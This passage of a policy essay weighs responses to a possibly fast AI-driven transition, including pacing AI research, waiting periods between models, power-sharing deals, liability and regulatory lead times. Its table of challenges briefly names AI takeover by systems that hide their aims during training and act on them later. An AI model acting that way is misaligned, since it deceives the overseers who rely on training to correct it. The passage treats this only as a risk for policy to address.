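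A fast transition would create a more serious difficulty, because correcting mistakes takes time. If people need two years to notice and fix a mistake, an economy that doubles every 15 years grows by 10 per cent in that time, while one that doubles every three months grows 256-fold. Collingridge's remedy works well at the present rate of growth but would work badly at the rates Hanson projects, unless people also found ways to notice mistakes much sooner.

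### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They ask what people should do if there is no time for trial and error.

Their argument starts from human research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimated that AI systems' capacity for research was growing at least 25-fold a year, because the systems were becoming more efficient and companies were running them on more chips. In their model, which allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative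 scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches that of people, which amounts to almost 10-million-fold growth in a decade.

That margin is huge, but it may not help if experiments are a hard limit. If scarce laboratories limited other sciences to a fourfold speed-up, as fixed compute might limit AI research, no amount of thinking would produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the average pace doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. They are right, but a century of progress in mathematics would change daily life much less than a century of progress in every field.

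"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" shows why speed itself is a problem by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In that decade, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote of the real crisis that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

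If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same path in less time. The danger comes from people and institutions staying as slow as they are now. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the twentieth century at its normal pace but being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They call the resulting decisions grand challenges, and describe many more of them than the familiar worry that AI itself will take control:

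| Challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | Systems that hide their aims during training and act on them later |
| Destructive technology | Insect-sized armed drones, one for every person on Earth |
| Concentration of power | A machine army that obeys a single leader |
| Locked-in values | Treaties that machines go on enforcing after both sides regret them |
| Digital minds | Voting rights for AI systems that can copy themselves |
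| Space | One country taking most of the Solar System's resources |
| Competition | Countries that neglect safety overtaking those that do not |
| Public reasoning | Cheap, skilled persuasion for any cause |
| Abundance | Enormous wealth that reaches only a few people |

They accept that the list is incomplete, and that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the main challenges of the following century, however hard they tried. The list is therefore more useful as a guide to where trouble might come from than as a set of predictions.

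### What can wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend early work on a problem if it will arrive before AI can help with it, if the chance to act will disappear, or if work now would bring useful AI help sooner. They agree that some other problems can wait. Some people think nearly all preparation can wait, because the other challenges will not matter if advanced AI turns out to be hostile, and if it is trustworthy, it can solve them better than we can.

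Searching for new drugs is their example of work that may not be worth expanding now. Suppose a team finds two promising compounds a year, and in three years AI will find two a week. By then the team will have found six compounds, which would take AI three weeks. The early work is still worth doing for patients who need those drugs soon, but it makes almost no difference after that. Trials in people, however, can't speed up nearly as much. If AI is going to produce a hundred promising compounds a year, it would make sense to prepare hospitals and regulators to test them, and that preparation has to begin before the AI is available.

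An agreement to share power is one preparation that has to be made early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if it wins the race to superhuman AI. Suppose the winner would keep 80 per cent of the world's resources and give the loser 20, and that each country values its share by the square root, so that each additional portion matters less than the one before. The deal would then lower the value the winner gets from 1 to 0.89 and raise the loser's from 0 to 0.45.

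| Chance of winning | Expected value without a deal | Expected value with a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 |

If the two countries are equally likely to win, both gain from the deal. Once one of them has more than about an 81 per cent chance of winning, it does better by refusing. The opportunity for a deal therefore ends before either has won, and perhaps before outsiders can tell who is ahead.

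The hard part is making the winner keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit this, and suggest that AI might eventually help enforce such treaties. But that help may come only after the chance to agree has gone. An early promise without enforcement would still have some value, though much less than the table implies, because the winner would lose allies by breaking it.

Other tasks are also worth starting early, because officials need years to learn a subject, and politicians and company heads who take office now may still be there when a transition begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements on space by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted almost sixty years. But they see little value in most people preparing for nanotechnology now, because they expect it to arrive late in the transition.

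Their test has an advantage over a timetable because it depends on the order of events, not their dates. A forecaster can be decades wrong about when AI will transform research and still be right that negotiating a treaty takes longer than copying software.

### Resilience without a forecast

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how fast AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that its effects will spread over decades, as those of electricity did. They recommend making society more resilient, so that it can better absorb and recover from shocks that nobody has predicted in detail. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because one organisation's failure would then do more damage.

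MacAskill and Moorhouse reach some of the same conclusions from a very different forecast. They want several democratic countries to have data centres and many people to have access to the best AI. They also recommend stockpiling protective equipment and installing ultraviolet lights that kill airborne germs in public buildings. These would help against influenza as well as an engineered disease, so even a government that thinks a transition is a century away has reason to buy them.

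Resilience depends on having enough time to recover between shocks. If recovery from a major shock takes two years, a society can recover between shocks that come every ten years, but not between shocks that come every six months. Some harms, such as a disease that kills most people or a dictatorship that nobody can remove, may prevent recovery however much time there is. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is therefore most convincing if they are right about the pace of change, although most of the measures they propose are worth having even if they are wrong.

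Defence is also easier in some fields than in others. Defenders can use a new AI model to find and repair software faults before attackers get access to the model, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The US government has a 30-day early-access programme for this purpose. Nobody can repair human bodies in the same way, so protection against new diseases has to be in place much earlier.

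Fist and colleagues look for "low-regret" policies, which would do little harm if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than some people fear. Such policies should focus on serious and irreversible harms, leave people free to use existing AI, and bring benefits even without a transition. They should not penalise cautious companies and countries or create powers that governments are likely to misuse. One reason to act now is that an unprepared government might respond to public anger with hasty measures, such as broad bans on data centres.

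They propose 23 measures, some of which fit these criteria better than others. Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics clearly fit, as does the proposed budget of at least $84 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small sum for an industry of this size. Tighter controls on chip exports are riskier. These controls may slow competitors, but they could also make it harder to cooperate with China on safety, which is another of the 23 measures.

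### Triggers and automatic rules

If the date of a transition is uncertain, people can agree in advance what to do when certain signs appear. Fist and colleagues want the government to identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and to set a threshold for each. Beyond the threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and chips from that research to making AI safer, strengthening society's defences, or putting existing AI to use.

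MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people could agree to say the intelligence explosion has begun once AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that otherwise each step will seem too small to justify a response. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude led in August was already about halfway to that mark. But even when AI passes the mark, the remaining tasks could keep progress at its old pace.

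The pace is also hard to measure. According to Fist and colleagues, in August 2026 Anthropic's tests had put its latest models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. By November, a new model had also risen above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index. A government that relied on Anthropic's tests would have acted months before one that relied on Epoch AI's.

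Governments could require less evidence for cheaper measures. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm in a transition is worth taking if the chance of a transition is above 2 per cent. If it cost $20 billion, the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. Governments could therefore collect data and train officials while evidence is weak, and wait for strong evidence before imposing expensive restrictions, though that evidence may come late.

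Sometimes a government can avoid choosing a threshold. Unemployment insurance pays out more in a recession without anyone forecasting it. A law could similarly share a tenth of all income from capital equally among citizens. If capital receives 40 per cent of national income, the payments total 4 per cent of national income. If machines replace most workers and capital's share rises to 80 per cent, the payments rise to 8 per cent of what would probably be a much larger income. Whether that would be enough to live on depends on how much the economy had grown. Nobody would have to predict when machines will replace workers, but the law would have to be passed while workers still have enough political influence to secure it.

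### Slowing the feedback loop

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By August it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fist and colleagues. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not specify how or when anyone should use it.

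Pacing differs from a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, comparing a pause to pressing a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine unless the driver can turn it off. Fist and colleagues likewise think a paced form of automated research might still improve AI much faster than today.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law for the leading developers that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the general pace of progress. He opposes stopping AI development because he thinks a halt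 would be unworkable, would delay great benefits, and might let authoritarian states get ahead.

The speed limit is a waiting period. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), though Amodei said it might lengthen this. The difference is large if waiting is all that limits the pace. Suppose each model doubles the quality of AI software and hands over to the next as soon as the wait ends:

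| Wait | Most generations in a year | Greatest improvement in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 67 million-fold |
| 60 days | 6 | 64-fold |
| 90 days | 4 | 16-fold |

In practice training also takes time, so none of these limits would apply exactly. The table still shows why the length of the wait matters more as the loop gets faster. Today a 14-day wait hardly slows a company that needs months to train a model, but if training took only days, a 90-day wait would almost entirely determine the pace.

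A legal minimum time for each round of improvement would rule out a finite-time singularity, but not very rapid growth. A company could also keep using its older models during the wait, or present a major improvement as a minor update. The law would need a good definition of a new model, and inspectors who could check how companies use their models internally.

As an alternative, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention speeding up progress now to slow the fastest period later. If software can improve a millionfold before it reaches a limit, that is about 20 doublings. Only ten would remain for the intelligence explosion if people achieved the first ten before AI took over the research. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also think the limit is very far away, since language models learn perhaps 100,000 times less efficiently than people. At the rate they report, about threefold a year, an extra year of progress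 would use up only about one and a half doublings, which seems a small gain for starting the explosion earlier.

### Who would control the pace

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies shape to keep out competitors. His reason, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, is that audits and assessments are fixed costs. If they came to $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million could not survive. He adds that such rules do not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

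Sacks is right about fixed costs, but a law could exempt developers below a certain size, and Amodei's proposals are for the most advanced AI. Sacks's argument is still strong for a start-up that wants to become a leading developer, because it would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, so an exemption would also leave a gap.

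The writer Dave Karpf shares some of the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it. He thinks this is a reason for others to set the rules. A rule isn't bad just because Anthropic would gain from it, but that gain is a good reason for governments to get their own evidence about how long a wait should be.

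According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval. Companies would be careful because people they injured could sue them. This needs no forecast and costs careful companies little. It works badly for the largest risks, because no company can pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $1 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei, who wants both liability and regulation, and agrees that neither should replace the other.

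Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. According to Scientific American, it also wanted a credible way to show that they had slowed. The same article quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine. Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is some evidence against his view. But its choice of 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, is evidence of how much competition still limits what it will do alone.

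Under an international agreement to limit AI training, inspectors would need to be able to tell whether a data centre was training a forbidden model. Fist and colleagues therefore propose sites for testing such checks and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it is running. Engineers can develop these before governments agree on any limit. Without them, a government that later wanted a limit would have no way to check compliance.

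### How long rules take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for systems such as those that select job applicants, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU has now postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Unless the EU postpones them again, the first of these duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal.

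The White House has moved much faster. AI companies signed its voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six of them agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

The table uses the lead-time rule from Li and colleagues' model to compare these periods with a fast transition. It shows the shortest doubling time of AI software at which a response can still be started with a 95 per cent probability of being ready in time. The last column assumes that the response starts when AI takes over all AI research and software is doubling every 4.5 months.

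| Response | Time needed | Latest doubling time at which to start | Chance of being ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and auditors under the accord | 3 months | 1.4 months | over 99% |
| First EU duties, from December 2026 | 12 months | 5.6 months | 86% |
| Later EU duties, from December 2026 | 20 months | 9.3 months | 38% |
| First EU duties, from the original proposal | 79 months | 37 months | almost none |

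A law like the AI Act would therefore have to exist long before such a transition began. The same is true of the transition Hanson projected, which would take only a few years. In a slow transition like Nordhaus's, Europe could write several such laws one after another.

The accord was quick partly because it is voluntary. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there were no new laws and "no real enforcement". Hiring an auditor within three months is also much easier than deciding what the auditor may forbid. So the comparison shows only that companies can take some first steps in time, not that the American approach would control a fast transition better.

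Definitions, powers and penalties are slow to negotiate, so lawmakers could save time by negotiating them now. The strictest duties could then begin when a measured threshold is passed instead of on a fixed date. However, rules written for AI in 2027 might fit the AI of 2035 badly. Collingridge's advice suggests making the rules easy to amend and having them expire unless lawmakers renew them.

### Which measures need a transition to be near

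A measure that is worth taking even if growth continues at its present rate is worth taking under every growth model. Such measures include defences against cyberattacks and epidemics, training officials to use AI, and improving the statistics on work and incomes. They would be even more valuable in a fast transition. A payment linked to capital's share of income would redistribute money even in normal times, so its value then depends on one's politics. But it would grow without a new law if machines replaced workers.

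Other measures are worthwhile only if a transition is fairly near. An agreement between the United States and China to share the gains from superhuman AI would waste diplomatic effort if nobody built it. A general pause in AI development is the clearest case. If AI changes the world as slowly as electricity did, a year's pause delays useful medicines and products and prevents little harm. If an intelligence explosion is a year away and nobody knows how to control the result, the same pause might be worth almost any sacrifice, provided that enough countries kept to it.

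The waiting period is less of a gamble than it seems, because it slows research more when the feedback loop is stronger, without anyone having to forecast the loop's strength. If a new model would contribute little to AI research, barring its use there for 90 days delays little progress, and customers can use it in the meantime. If it would speed up research enormously, the wait delays its developer a great deal, which is when slowing down matters most. Inspecting companies would still cost money whether the loop was strong or weak.
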